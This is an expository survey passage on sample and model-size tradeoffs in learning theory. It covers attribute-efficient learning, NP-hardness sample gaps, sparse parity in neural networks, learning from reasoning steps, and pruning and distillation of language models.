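A mail filter may look at 100,000 words when only ten matter. A learner is *attribute-efficient* if the amount of data it needs is polynomial in the number of relevant inputs, the length of the rule's description and the logarithm of the total number of inputs n. Such a learner needs only a little more data when the number of irrelevant words grows a thousandfold. Servedio measured the data by the number of wrong predictions a learner makes when it receives inputs one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction.

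He used the same chain construction with different parameters to build a class that an unbounded learner learns with a single mistake. Some polynomial-time algorithm also learns the class, but none learns it attribute-efficiently. The rule depends on only 2m of the n inputs, where m can be n^(1/log log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The hidden string is almost n bits long. An attribute-efficient learner may make only polynomially many mistakes in m, but an efficient learner errs on about half of the hidden bits when they come up one after another.

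This requires a permutation that resists attackers running in slightly more than polynomial time. Servedio calls the assumption non-standard but weak, because if it were false, Blum integers could be factored much faster than by any known method.

The result also depends on how one measures the length of a rule's description. Servedio counts the m bits of the secret, but the decision list written out in full has nearly n entries, and by that measure the ordinary efficient learner would count as attribute-efficient. Blum and Valiant originally asked whether a fast learner can be attribute-efficient on 1-decision lists with only r entries. An unbounded learner makes on the order of r·log n mistakes on these lists, and no known fast algorithm keeps its mistakes polynomial in r and log n.

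### A gap from NP-hardness

All these proofs assume cryptographic hardness. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) obtained a sample gap assuming only that NP is hard. Their construction replaces the secret key with the solution to a puzzle that appears openly in the examples.

Let φ be a logical formula that takes n bits to write down, so an assignment of its variables has at most n bits. If φ is satisfiable, an error-correcting code encodes its alphabetically first satisfying assignment as a string of cn bits, for some constant c. The rule f_φ takes a formula and a position as input. If the formula is φ, the label is the bit of the encoded assignment at that position, and otherwise the label is 0. If φ is unsatisfiable, f_φ always outputs 0.

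Take the formula

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT c).

Setting a to 1 would require both c and its negation to be true, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. The first satisfying assignment is 010. A simple code encodes it as the sums a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c modulo 2, which gives 0101011. Any two codewords of this code differ in four places, so a decoder can correct one wrong bit. The input consisting of this formula and position 4 has label 1.

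The class has VC dimension 1, the smallest possible for a class with more than one rule, because no two inputs can receive all four labellings. If the inputs have different formulas, they cannot both have label 1, because each rule outputs 1 only on its own formula. If they have the same formula, they can get only one pair of labels besides 0 and 0.

An unbounded learner needs only one positive example, because that example contains φ and the learner can then search for the assignment. For a fixed error, a constant number of examples is enough, but the search takes exponential time. An efficient learner can instead memorize the inputs labeled 1 and answer 0 on everything else, which takes on the order of n/ε examples and about as much time. With n = 1,000, c = 2 and the usual 1% tolerances, the unbounded learner needs 459 examples, and the finite-class bound guarantees that 139,000 are enough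 for the efficient one.

To prove that an efficient learner cannot manage with few examples, Blanc and colleagues turn it into an algorithm for satisfiability. Given a formula φ and a learner that uses m examples, the algorithm does the following.

1. Pick m random positions of the encoded assignment.
2. Go through all 2^m ways of labelling these positions with 0s and 1s.
3. For each labelling, run the learner on the m examples and ask its model for the labels of all cn positions.
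4. Decode the resulting string into an assignment and check whether it satisfies φ.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the labellings is correct. Given that labelling, the learner is likely to produce an accurate model, and the decoder corrects its few mistakes. Without the code, a model with 1% error could get a few variables wrong, and the resulting assignment might not satisfy φ. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the check, so the algorithm never accepts.

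The algorithm takes about 2^m times as long as the learner. If m is of order log n, that factor is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-time learner would put every NP problem in RP, the class of problems solvable in randomised polynomial time without ever wrongly accepting an input. Therefore, if NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time learner can learn the concept class from order log n examples.

A stronger assumption gives a sharper result. The *randomised exponential time hypothesis* is the assumption that, for some constant δ > 0, no randomised algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas with n variables and three literals per clause in time 2^(δn). If it holds, there is a constant δ′ such that no learner can learn the class from δ′n examples, even in time 2^(δ′n). A linear-time learner also needs only linearly many examples, so increasing the sample by a constant factor reduces the running time from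 exponential to linear.

Satisfiability gives at most a linear gap, because guessing n bits always solves it. For a larger gap, Blanc and colleagues use NP problems whose solutions have p(n) bits. If some such problem takes randomised algorithms time 2^Ω(p(n)), an unbounded learner needs only a constant number of examples, while an efficient one needs on the order of p(n). Each rule is a decision tree of size proportional to p(n). A variant works for uniformly random inputs, but the unbounded learner may then need up to order n examples.

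The theorem is also a converse to Pitt and Valiant's observation that if RP = NP, a polynomial-time learner can learn almost any commonly studied class with a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. Blanc and colleagues show that if RP ≠ NP, polynomial-time learners for some such class need a number of examples that no function of its VC dimension bounds. Together, the two results show that RP = NP is equivalent to being able to learn such classes quickly from few examples.

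### The barrier for proofs of complete unlearnability

It may seem surprising that NP-hardness was enough, because in 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao gave strong reasons, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, to think that it could not prove improper learning hard. They asked whether P ≠ NP implies that no efficient learner can learn polynomial-size circuits from any number of examples. The usual way to prove such a statement is a *reduction*, which would use a learner to solve satisfiability. The reduction turns a formula into a program that generates labelled examples, runs the learner on them, and decides whether the formula is satisfiable from the learner's success or from the model it produces.

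The difficulty is that an algorithm that inverts functions can replace the learner. The program uses random coin tosses to print an input x and a label. To predict the label of a given x, the algorithm finds coin tosses that would make the program print x, and uses the label printed with it. If the labels follow a rule, this label is correct. So if one-way functions do not exist, the reduction can solve typical instances without a learner.

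Applebaum and colleagues showed that if satisfiability reduces to learning circuits in a single round of requests to the learner, and the reduction uses the learner's models only to label inputs chosen in advance, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. This hierarchy is an infinite series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and theorists believe that all its levels are different. If the reduction uses any constant number of rounds, then average-case hardness in NP would imply one-way functions. This would rule out Pessiland, which would be a major breakthrough. The argument doesn't cover reductions with an unlimited number of rounds.

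The reduction of Blanc and colleagues uses a single round and treats the models as black boxes, so it is of the kind that supposedly collapses the hierarchy. It avoids this barrier because it works only for learners that see few examples. Applebaum and colleagues assume a learner that can request as many examples as it likes and is guaranteed to succeed only if all the examples follow a rule in the class. The reduction of Blanc and colleagues cannot generate such examples without knowing the assignment, so it guesses the labels. A batch of m guessed labels agrees with the true rule with probability 2^(−m). Trying all the guesses is feasible when m is small, but it is as slow as trying all the assignments when m reaches n. The proof therefore gives a lower bound only for learners with fewer examples than some small multiple of n. Above a larger multiple of n, no such bound could be true, because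 an efficient learner succeeds.

### What extra data does to the size of the model

With enough extra examples, an efficient learner can learn these classes, but its model won't necessarily get smaller. That depends on whether the learner can eventually recover the rule's short description from the data or only the rule's consequences.

| Class | Unbounded learner's model | Efficient learner's model, given enough data |
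|---|---|---|
| Decatur and colleagues, one bit per example | seed of n bits | more than p(n)/2 bits |
| Decatur and colleagues, three parts | order k bits | order k bits |
| Servedio's k-decision lists | key of m bits | more than half the length of the hidden string |
| Blanc and colleagues, satisfiability | order n bits | order n bits |

In the class with one bit per example, a learner can see the entire string G(s) and still not have the seed. Replacing G(s) with a random string, as Garg and colleagues did for the inner product, shows that an efficient learner needs a model of more than 8,192 bits to err on fewer than 10% of the 16,384 groups. Models of 8,192 bits or fewer together come that close to only about one in 2^508 of the possible strings. This bound holds for any number of examples, so the class has both a sample gap and a parameter gap, and extra data closes only the sample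 gap.

The same reasoning applies to Servedio's lists. His proof shows that the hidden string looks random even to an efficient observer who knows the end of the chain. Suppose all inputs have the right beginning and the hidden bits are equally likely to come up. For m = 128 and k = 2, an efficient learner with less than 10% error then needs a model of more than 4,064 bits, whereas the secret has 128 bits.

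In the three-part class, the efficient learner can decode the seed from the data and then use the same short description of the pseudorandom part as the unbounded learner. Both learners must also store a constant fraction of the random string u, so for a fixed error their models differ in length by at most a constant factor.

The satisfiability class does not force a parameter gap either, because the efficient learner can store φ and a table of the encoded assignment in (c + 1)n bits, while specifying φ alone takes n. For the classes with solutions of p(n) bits, specifying the puzzle also takes n bits, but a program that has to solve the puzzle before each prediction is not a fast model. A short, fast model would make the puzzle easy, because one could try every model of that length, decode its labels and check the result. So if solving the puzzles takes time 2^Ω(p(n)), a fast model must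 have on the order of p(n) bits, even if an unbounded learner produces it.

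## Sparse parity in neural networks: trading width, data and intermediate steps

Most of the results so far limit every efficient learner, whatever method it uses. Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. Some rules are hard for this method even though other fast algorithms learn them easily. The standard example is *sparse parity*. Each input consists of n random bits, its label is the parity of k of them, and the learner has to find out which k bits matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues) compares this to a light bulb with n switches, k of which toggle the light whatever the position of the others.

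For n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible triples, so about 17 bits specify the rule. By the same counting as for the pseudorandom inner product, 24 examples identify the right one with 99% confidence. A very small network can compute the rule. If t is the number of 1s among the three relevant bits, the label is

[t]₊ − 2[t − 1]₊ + 2[t − 2]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This takes three ReLU neurons.

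### What a learner can get from averages

If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, a parity becomes a product of inputs. Consider a network with output h(x), trained to reduce the squared error (h(x) − y)²/2, where y is the label. The gradient for one weight is the average of (h(x) − y)·g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which h(x) changes with that weight. Only the average of y·g(x) depends on the unknown parity, so a training step measures how strongly the parity correlates with each weight's function g.

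Michael Kearns's *statistical query model* covers all learners of this kind. The learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within τ of the average of φ(x, y). It never sees individual examples. Estimating an average this precisely takes about 1/τ² random examples.

Parities are hard to learn in this model because any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them perpendicular as functions. If g takes values between −1 and 1, Pythagoras' theorem then implies that the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with g. For all the others, 0 is a valid answer to the query, so the learner finds out only that the unknown parity is not one of those few. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this argument for the class of all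 2^n parities, which takes exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance to learn.

Edelman and colleagues turned the argument into a bound on training. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the precision of the gradients and δ the probability of success. If

rT/τ² ≤ (δ/2) · C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n, then for some choice of the k bits, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps do not depend on the rule at all. A learner can escape the bound with a large network, many steps, precise gradients (which means much data) or luck, and it can combine these four.

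The proof needs no assumption about one-way functions or P and NP, because the learner in this model sees only averages. For n = 100 and k = 20, there are about 5.4 × 10^20 candidate parities. A network with a million weights that takes 100,000 steps with τ = 0.01 has rT/τ² = 10^15, so it fails on some of these parities with probability above 99.999%. For k = 3, however, the bound rules out almost nothing. A network with 300 hidden neurons has about 30,600 weights and exceeds the limit within three steps.

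### Adding examples together, and what noise does

Gaussian elimination learns any parity of 100 bits from about 107 noise-free examples, including the 20-bit parities that the large network fails to learn. It works by adding examples together, which a statistical query cannot do because its function φ takes one example at a time.

Adding examples also adds their errors. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of L labels is right with probability

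1/2 + (1 − 2η)^L / 2.

Elimination on 100 unknowns adds up about 50 equations to isolate one bit. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the resulting bit is correct with probability 50.0007%. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, 107 examples contain no error about 90% of the time. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) describes the general form of this limit. Among any n + 1 inputs, some add up to zero, and their labels must too if none is wrong. Checking this distinguishes noisy parity labels from random ones as long as the error rate is slightly below 1/n.

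Learning parities from noisier labels is called *learning parity with noise*, which Blum, Furst and colleagues proposed as a basis for cryptography in 1993. It is the modulo-2 counterpart of learning with errors. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026), the best known algorithms take time 2^Θ(n/log n) when the error rate is constant, and theorists conjecture that the problem stays hard at error rates as low as 1/√n.

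Sparse parities are easier, since a learner can try every set of k bits. With 100 bits, k = 3 and 10% of the labels wrong, the right triple agrees with about 90% of the examples and a wrong one with about half. About 210 examples are enough to find the right triple with 99% confidence. This search is a statistical query algorithm, and it uses about as many queries as the lower bound requires. No known method does much better when labels are noisy. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that the best known algorithm takes time n^(ck) for a constant c below 1, and that theorists conjecture that none takes time n^o(k).

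### How a neuron finds the relevant bits

With gradient descent, a single neuron can pick up a signal about which inputs determine the label, without going through a list of candidate sets. Suppose there are five ±1 inputs, the label is y = x₁x₂, and a neuron starts with equal weights, so that it is on when most of the inputs are +1. The gradient for the weight of x₁ depends on the average of y·x₁ over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Since x₁ · x₁ = 1, this product is just x₂. Of the 16 inputs that switch the neuron on, 11 have x₂ = +1 and 5 have x₂ = −1, so the average is clearly positive. For x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 on 7 of the 16 inputs and −1 on 9, so the average is slightly negative. One step can therefore increase the weights of x₁ and x₂ and reduce the other three.

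In general, the gradient for a relevant input measures the neuron's correlation with a parity of k − 1 bits, while for an irrelevant input the parity has k + 1 bits. Correlations with larger parities are weaker, an effect called the *Fourier gap*, which Edelman and colleagues credit to earlier work by Barak and others. If the neuron has equal weights on s inputs, the signal for a relevant input is about s^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of s^(k−1) examples.

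A neuron that starts with fewer inputs therefore needs less data, but it can find the rule this way only if its s inputs include the k relevant ones, which has probability about (s/n)^k. A wide network has many such neurons, and only a few of them need to include the relevant inputs. Edelman and colleagues proved for even k that a network with order (n/s)^k neurons, each starting with s inputs, learns from order s^(k−1) · n² · log n examples. If s is proportional to n, the width need not grow with n, but the network needs about n^(k+1) examples. If s is constant, order n² log n examples are enough, but the width grows as n^k.

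Another of their experiments supports the idea that a few neurons with lucky starting weights learn the parity. They trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on parities of 5 bits out of 50, kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset those to their starting values and trained them alone. The error soon fell, whereas most random networks of five neurons made no such progress.

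### The experiments on width and data

Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs on networks with one hidden layer. They varied n from 50 to 300, the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons, and the number of training examples from 100 to a million, and used k = 3 and k = 4. For each combination, they trained 50 networks for 100,000 steps and counted a run as successful if its final test error was at most 10%. With n = 100, k = 3 and the usual random starting weights, they report these percentages of successful runs.

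| Hidden neurons | 3,000 examples | 6,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 26 | 4 | 50 |
| 300 | 12 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 3,000 examples, widening the network from 300 to 100,000 neurons raises the success rate from 12% to 96%. At a width of 300, doubling the number of examples also makes training succeed. The widest network has about 10 million weights, and it learns a 17-bit rule from 3,000 examples. Bounds that count the models a network could represent, such as the finite-class bound, suggest that a wider network needs more data, but here it needed less. Across the grid, greater width never reduced the success rate by more than the margin of error.

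More data sometimes lowered the success rate. At a width of 300, it fell from 100% with 6,000 examples to 56% with 30,000, and then recovered with still more. The drop was larger for n = 200 and k = 3, where networks with 300 neurons succeeded in 92% of runs with 20,000 examples and in none with 100,000. Networks with 100,000 neurons succeeded in all runs with either number of examples. Edelman and colleagues do not explain the drop, but they found that its location depends on the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights at every step.

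Starting weights also matter. With n = 300, k = 3, a million examples and 10,000 neurons, no run succeeded with the usual starting weights, but every run succeeded when each neuron started with nonzero weights on just two random inputs. Edelman and colleagues also tried greater width and sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks with tabular data. In results they call preliminary, width nearly always helped, sparse starting weights sometimes did, and some networks did better than tuned random forests, the usual strong method for such data.

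### Later results on gradient descent

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two weaknesses of the statistical query bound. The bound lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradients, and it shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity. In practice, networks also fail on one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir proved that this has to happen for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise in each step. The correlation between the network and the parity stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of steps, the width or another setting is exponential in k. This is because the on/off pattern of a neuron with random weights typically has an exponentially small correlation with a large parity, so the gradients disappear in the noise.

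The constants in this theorem are so large that, for 2,500 inputs, 1,000 neurons, noise of size 1 and 100,000 steps, it applies only to parities of more than about 2,000 bits. Real networks fail on much smaller ones. The result also holds only for ordinary networks. Shoshani and Shamir note that Abbe, Sandon and others designed artificial networks on which stochastic gradient descent carries out Gaussian elimination and so learns every parity. The statistical query bound doesn't apply to these designs because their updates depend on the exact values of individual examples.

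*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) generalised the difficulty beyond parities. A *random feature* model is a weighted sum of d functions picked at random before training, and the learner adjusts only the weights. Suppose gradient descent on a network with p weights learns every rule in a class, for every distribution of inputs, in T steps with gradients rounded to precision c. Karchmer and Malach proved that, for any way of picking a random rule from the class, a weighted sum of random features then approximates the rule with probability 99%, and the number of features needed is polynomial in Tp/c.

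The proof first replaces gradient descent with statistical queries. This step requires batches large enough that rounding the gradients hides individual examples, which excludes the specially constructed networks that run Gaussian elimination. The proof then shows that a single random feature predicts slightly better than chance, and uses boosting to combine many such features into an accurate predictor. Polynomially many random features cannot approximate most parities, so this kind of gradient descent cannot learn parities under all distributions. The theorem does not apply to learners that only have to succeed on one distribution, and parities become much easier for gradient descent when the input bits are suitably biased.

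A very wide network also uses random features if its hidden weights barely move during training. A learner with fixed features needs on the order of n^k examples for sparse parity, or about a million for n = 100 and k = 3. The networks of Edelman and colleagues succeeded with 3,000 examples, so their hidden neurons must have changed substantially during training.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (October 2026) measures width by the number of linearly independent functions among the hidden neurons, so copies of one neuron count once. For sparse parity, it finds that this effective width times the number of fresh examples must reach about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. A network of constant width therefore needs about n^(k−1) examples, and a wider one needs proportionally fewer. This agrees with the bound of Edelman and colleagues, which counts weights instead of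 neurons, since each neuron has n weights. The relation between width and examples assumes that the network changes little while evidence accumulates. The experiments that support it are small, with k = 3 and at most 11 inputs.

More data does not always help other kinds of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and plain multi-layer networks on parities of half of their input bits. The plain networks improved steadily with more data. With a fixed budget of 10,000 steps, the transformers learned more slowly as the number of different examples grew, and eventually reached lower accuracy. Their accuracy on the training examples was also low, so they were failing to fit the data, not just to generalise. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data. The comparison between the two kinds of network is rough,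 since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

### What sparse parity shares with the parameter gap

As with the pseudorandom inner product, a short model exists, but the learner needs far more adjustable numbers than that model contains. The bounds on sparse parity are narrower than Garg and colleagues' theorem, which covers every efficient learner. They apply only to learners that work with averages, and so not to Gaussian elimination, which finds the k positions from noise-free examples and can output them as a 17-bit model.

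For constant k, the rule can be learned in polynomial time despite the statistical query bound, because trying all sets of k bits takes about n^k steps. For n = 100 and k = 3, a laptop does this in well under a second, even with noisy labels. If k grows with n and the labels are noisy, the search takes more than polynomial time, and under the conjecture so does every other method. But the rule would then be unlearnable at any model size, as with pseudorandom functions, so there would be no gap between small and large models. Vardi's result on juntas likewise rules out learning altogether.

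The extra width also has a different purpose in sparse parity than in the pseudorandom inner product, where the large model stores information that no efficient learner can compress. In sparse parity, the extra neurons only help to find the rule and are unnecessary afterwards. Anyone with an accurate network can flip one input bit at a time, see which flips change the answer, and replace the whole network with three neurons.

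### Why showing the steps helps

Showing the learner intermediate steps between the input and the label also makes the search easier, as width and data do. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 3, 17 and 42 of a 100-bit input, and each example also lists the running parities x₃ and x₃ + x₁₇, followed by the label. The first entry equals one input bit, which the learner can find by checking all 100 one at a time. The sum of the first two entries equals another input bit, and the sum of the last two equals the third, so the learner can find those the same way. This takes at most 300 comparisons, instead of a search through 161,700 triples. Each comparison is an average, so a statistical query learner can make it.

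Seeing even part of the calculation can help a network learn a parity. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one relevant bit turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two. It cites a conjecture that standard fully connected networks of fixed size need on the order of n^(k−1) steps of gradient descent, each with a new example, to learn a parity of k bits out of n. For n = 100, ignoring constants, revealing the bit would reduce 10,000 steps to 100.

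The steps can also make a cryptographically hard rule easy to learn. In the toy RSA system with N = 55, Alice decrypts 13 by multiplying together some of the powers 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. If she considers them in order and writes down the running product modulo 55 each time, she gets

13, 52, 52, 2, 7.

The product does not change at the third power, so she skipped it and used the other four. Her secret exponent is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 27, and knowing it is enough to factor N. A single decryption with its steps therefore reveals the key. Without the steps, predicting even the last bit of the message is as hard as breaking RSA. Eve can make examples with final answers herself, but not the steps, because they depend on the secret exponent.

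*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general setting, which it takes from earlier work in 2025 and traces back to an idea of Rivest and Sloan. A *reasoner* is a fixed rule f that reads a string of bits and appends one more bit to it, repeating this T times. The T new bits are its chain of steps, and the last one is the answer. In the paper's main example, f is a halfspace over the last d bits.

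A learner that sees only inputs and answers must learn the combined effect of T applications of f, which is cryptographically hard. If it also sees the intermediate steps, each input gives it T labelled examples of f itself, because each bit is the label of the string before it. The learner can fit a halfspace to these examples by linear programming. It then runs its copy of f for T steps on new inputs, so its model has the same short form as the original. Even without the steps, order d²/ε examples determine the answers to within an error of ε, so the difficulty in that case is computational and not a lack of data.

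### Steps written by different reasoners

This result assumes that a single reasoner wrote all the steps, but real collections of worked solutions for language models combine many sources. MathInstruct, which Joshi and colleagues discuss, has 13 parts, including step-by-step explanations, competition solutions and executable programs. They found that learning can become hard again when several reasoners always reach the same correct answers by different steps.

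The first hardness result needs only two reasoners, and the learner knows which one wrote each chain. The construction uses Regev's cryptosystem. In a toy version with numbers modulo 23, Alice computes a number S from the ciphertext and reads a 0 if S is within 5 of a multiple of 23, and a 1 otherwise. Two reasoners can check this in opposite ways.

- Reasoner A checks, for each of the seven relevant multiples of 23, whether S is far from it. It answers 1 if all seven checks succeed.
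- Reasoner B checks, for each of the six relevant points halfway between two multiples, whether S is close to it. It answers 1 if any check succeeds.

Suppose that reasoner A wrote steps only for ciphertexts whose answer is 1, and reasoner B only for those whose answer is 0. Every chain from A shows seven successful checks, and every chain from B shows six failed ones. The learner could have written these chains from the answers alone, so the steps give it no information about the key. If either reasoner had written steps for all the ciphertexts, the learner could have learned each check separately, because each is a halfspace once the input includes the products of pairs of bits.

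Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on data of this kind. The proof assumes either that certain lattice problems stay hard for quantum computers even in subexponential time, or that local pseudorandom generators exist. Under the first assumption, the result holds for chains with only slightly more than log d steps. Under the second, it holds for chains whose length grows without bound as d grows, however slowly. The hardness depends on the learner being unable to tell which reasoner would have handled a new input. If it could learn this, it could train one model for each reasoner and pass each input to the right one.

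Without that ability, the learner can still run both models and list both chains, one of which is almost certainly valid. In the toy case, the two chains are seven successes followed by a 1 and six failures followed by a 0. Joshi and colleagues believe this is the first proof that producing a short list containing a correct solution can be easy while picking out the correct one is cryptographically hard.

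In the second hardness result, a randomly chosen reasoner writes each chain, and the learner does not know which one. Learning is again hard under the same assumptions, although the proof requires the number of reasoners to grow slowly with d. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough. If someone sorted the chains by reasoner, the learner could learn from any one reasoner's chains alone. A small sorted collection can therefore be more useful than a much larger mixed one, even if every chain in the mixture is correct.

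Learning becomes efficient again if the learner can choose which inputs it gets steps for. It starts with many inputs that have answers but no steps. In each round, it selects a batch of them, and one reasoner writes the steps for the whole batch. An adversary may choose a different reasoner for each round, after seeing the batch. In the example from Regev's system, the learner can put ciphertexts of both kinds into one batch. Reasoner A then has to show which of its checks fail when the answer is 0, and these failures give information about the key.

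The learner trains one model per batch and combines them by boosting. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the desired accuracy, and the size of each batch is at most on the order of the VC dimension of the whole question-to-answer class. The number of chains needed per round does not depend on ε, although the number of plain answers grows like 1/ε. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the learner could choose all its batches in advance.

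## Shrinking trained neural networks: does the parameter gap appear in practice?

For the pseudorandom inner product, no efficient procedure can cut the learner's model to half its length and keep a useful accuracy. But engineers routinely shrink trained neural networks, often with little loss of accuracy. The theorem applies only to the learner's final model, so a network's size during training doesn't count if the learner shrinks it afterwards. Whenever shrinking preserves accuracy, there is no parameter gap between the large size and the small one, and any gap must lie below the smallest size that compression has reached.

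### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

*Pruning* removes weights from a trained network. Structured pruning deletes whole parts, such as layers or channels, which makes the network faster on ordinary hardware. Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. Wanda, a sparse pruning rule, scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually about 0.01 scores 0.005, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of about 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. Engineers usually train the pruned network further to recover lost accuracy.

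*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. Four-bit quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values, which shrinks a network with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 4 gigabytes. Engineers would still count 8 billion parameters, but Garg and colleagues count bits, so by their measure the model is a quarter as long.

*Distillation* trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate a trained one, the teacher. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, which contain more information than a single correct label. With language models, the student either trains on text the teacher generated (off-policy distillation) or generates text and receives the teacher's scores for it (on-policy distillation).

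### Halving a language model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruning with training a small network from the start. They trained a network with the 8-billion-weight architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, pruned it to about 4.5 billion weights, and trained what remained on 50 billion more tokens. They also trained networks of the pruned network's shape from random weights, either on those 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion.

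The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight question-answering tests. Guessing would score about 34%, and the unpruned network scored 68.6%.

| Parts removed (method) | Pruned, then retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| channels (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| channels (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
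| layers, channels and heads (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| two of every four weights (Wanda) | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| two of every four weights (SparseGPT) | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| any weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| any weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

The best pruned network came within half a point of its parent with the extra 50 billion tokens. Every pruned network scored 4 to 9 points higher than the one trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. When the network trained from scratch received all 250 billion tokens, the difference was less than two points in either direction.

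Xu and colleagues conclude that with equal total data, only sparse pruning keeps an advantage. The averages support this only weakly, since two of the structured methods also stay ahead and one of the sparse methods falls behind. Each average is uncertain by about 0.4 points, based on the paper's error estimates for the eight tests. Each setting also had only one training run.

The weights that survive pruning are a good starting point for retraining, even when the pruned network performs poorly. A network whose channels were pruned with the Minitron method scored 33.5%, no better than guessing. After retraining, it reached 66.3%, whereas a network of the same shape with random starting weights reached 59.9% on the same 50 billion tokens. This advantage shrinks with more training. For networks that lost half their layers, it fell from 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens to 0.8 points after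 500 billion.

At this scale, the large network was therefore hardly needed to find the small one. But the test is mild, because it shrinks the network less than twofold, while the inner product's string was 128 times as long as its seed. Xu and colleagues also cut the network to 1.5 billion weights. With layers removed, it did no better than a network trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens (48.1% against 48.3%). With channels removed, it scored 59.3% and kept a lead of about five points. Both scored far below the parent, and the comparison with 250 billion tokens covers only the half-size networks.

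Distillation, which Xu and colleagues did not test, can save much more training compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the report on Qwen3, a family of language models, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, in 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, used 17,920. In another experiment the paper summarises, a student with 8 billion weights scored 60% after training on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The text lists a teacher with 32 billion weights, but a footnote lists one with 8 billion, so the student may have been no smaller than its teacher.

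*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students can learn more from the short reasoning of a weaker teacher than from the long reasoning of a frontier model.

### Lottery tickets

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested whether a small network could have trained alone. They trained a network, deleted most of its weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained the small network again. It could match the full one. With new random starting weights, the same small network did much worse. They conjectured that every large random network contains a sparse subnetwork that can be trained to match the whole, a "winning ticket" in a lottery of starting weights. Edelman and colleagues followed the same procedure in their parity experiment when they retrained five neurons out of a hundred.

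In the same year, Zhuang Liu and others found limits to this in image classifiers. After structured pruning, training the smaller architecture from random weights worked as well as or better than keeping the inherited weights. After sparse pruning, training from scratch fell short on larger tasks. Utku Evci and others later found that training with a fixed pattern of missing weights can get stuck, and that letting the pattern change during training helps.

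Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, offer a reason why a ticket fails with new starting weights. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so the role of neuron 3 in one training run may fall to neuron 17 in another. A pattern of deleted weights from the first run then deletes the wrong ones in the second. Reordering the pattern to match the new start significantly raised accuracy on the CIFAR and ImageNet image collections, so what looked like luck in the starting weights was partly a mismatch between the weights and the pattern.

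Xu and colleagues tested the same point in language models at a much larger scale. They trained sparse networks from scratch with a fixed pattern of missing weights and new random starting values, the combination that failed in 2019. These networks did worse than the pruned networks when data was limited, but the gap nearly disappeared with more data, falling to within 1.2 points at 250 billion tokens.

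### Small networks that training misses

On other tasks, training fails to find a small network that exists. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026, the smallest entry with weights set by hand had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. In October, *Infinity Machine* (2026) reported that an AI agent had designed a network with 5 parameters from the contest's rules alone, in eight minutes for $1.05. The network added all 10,010 test pairs correctly.

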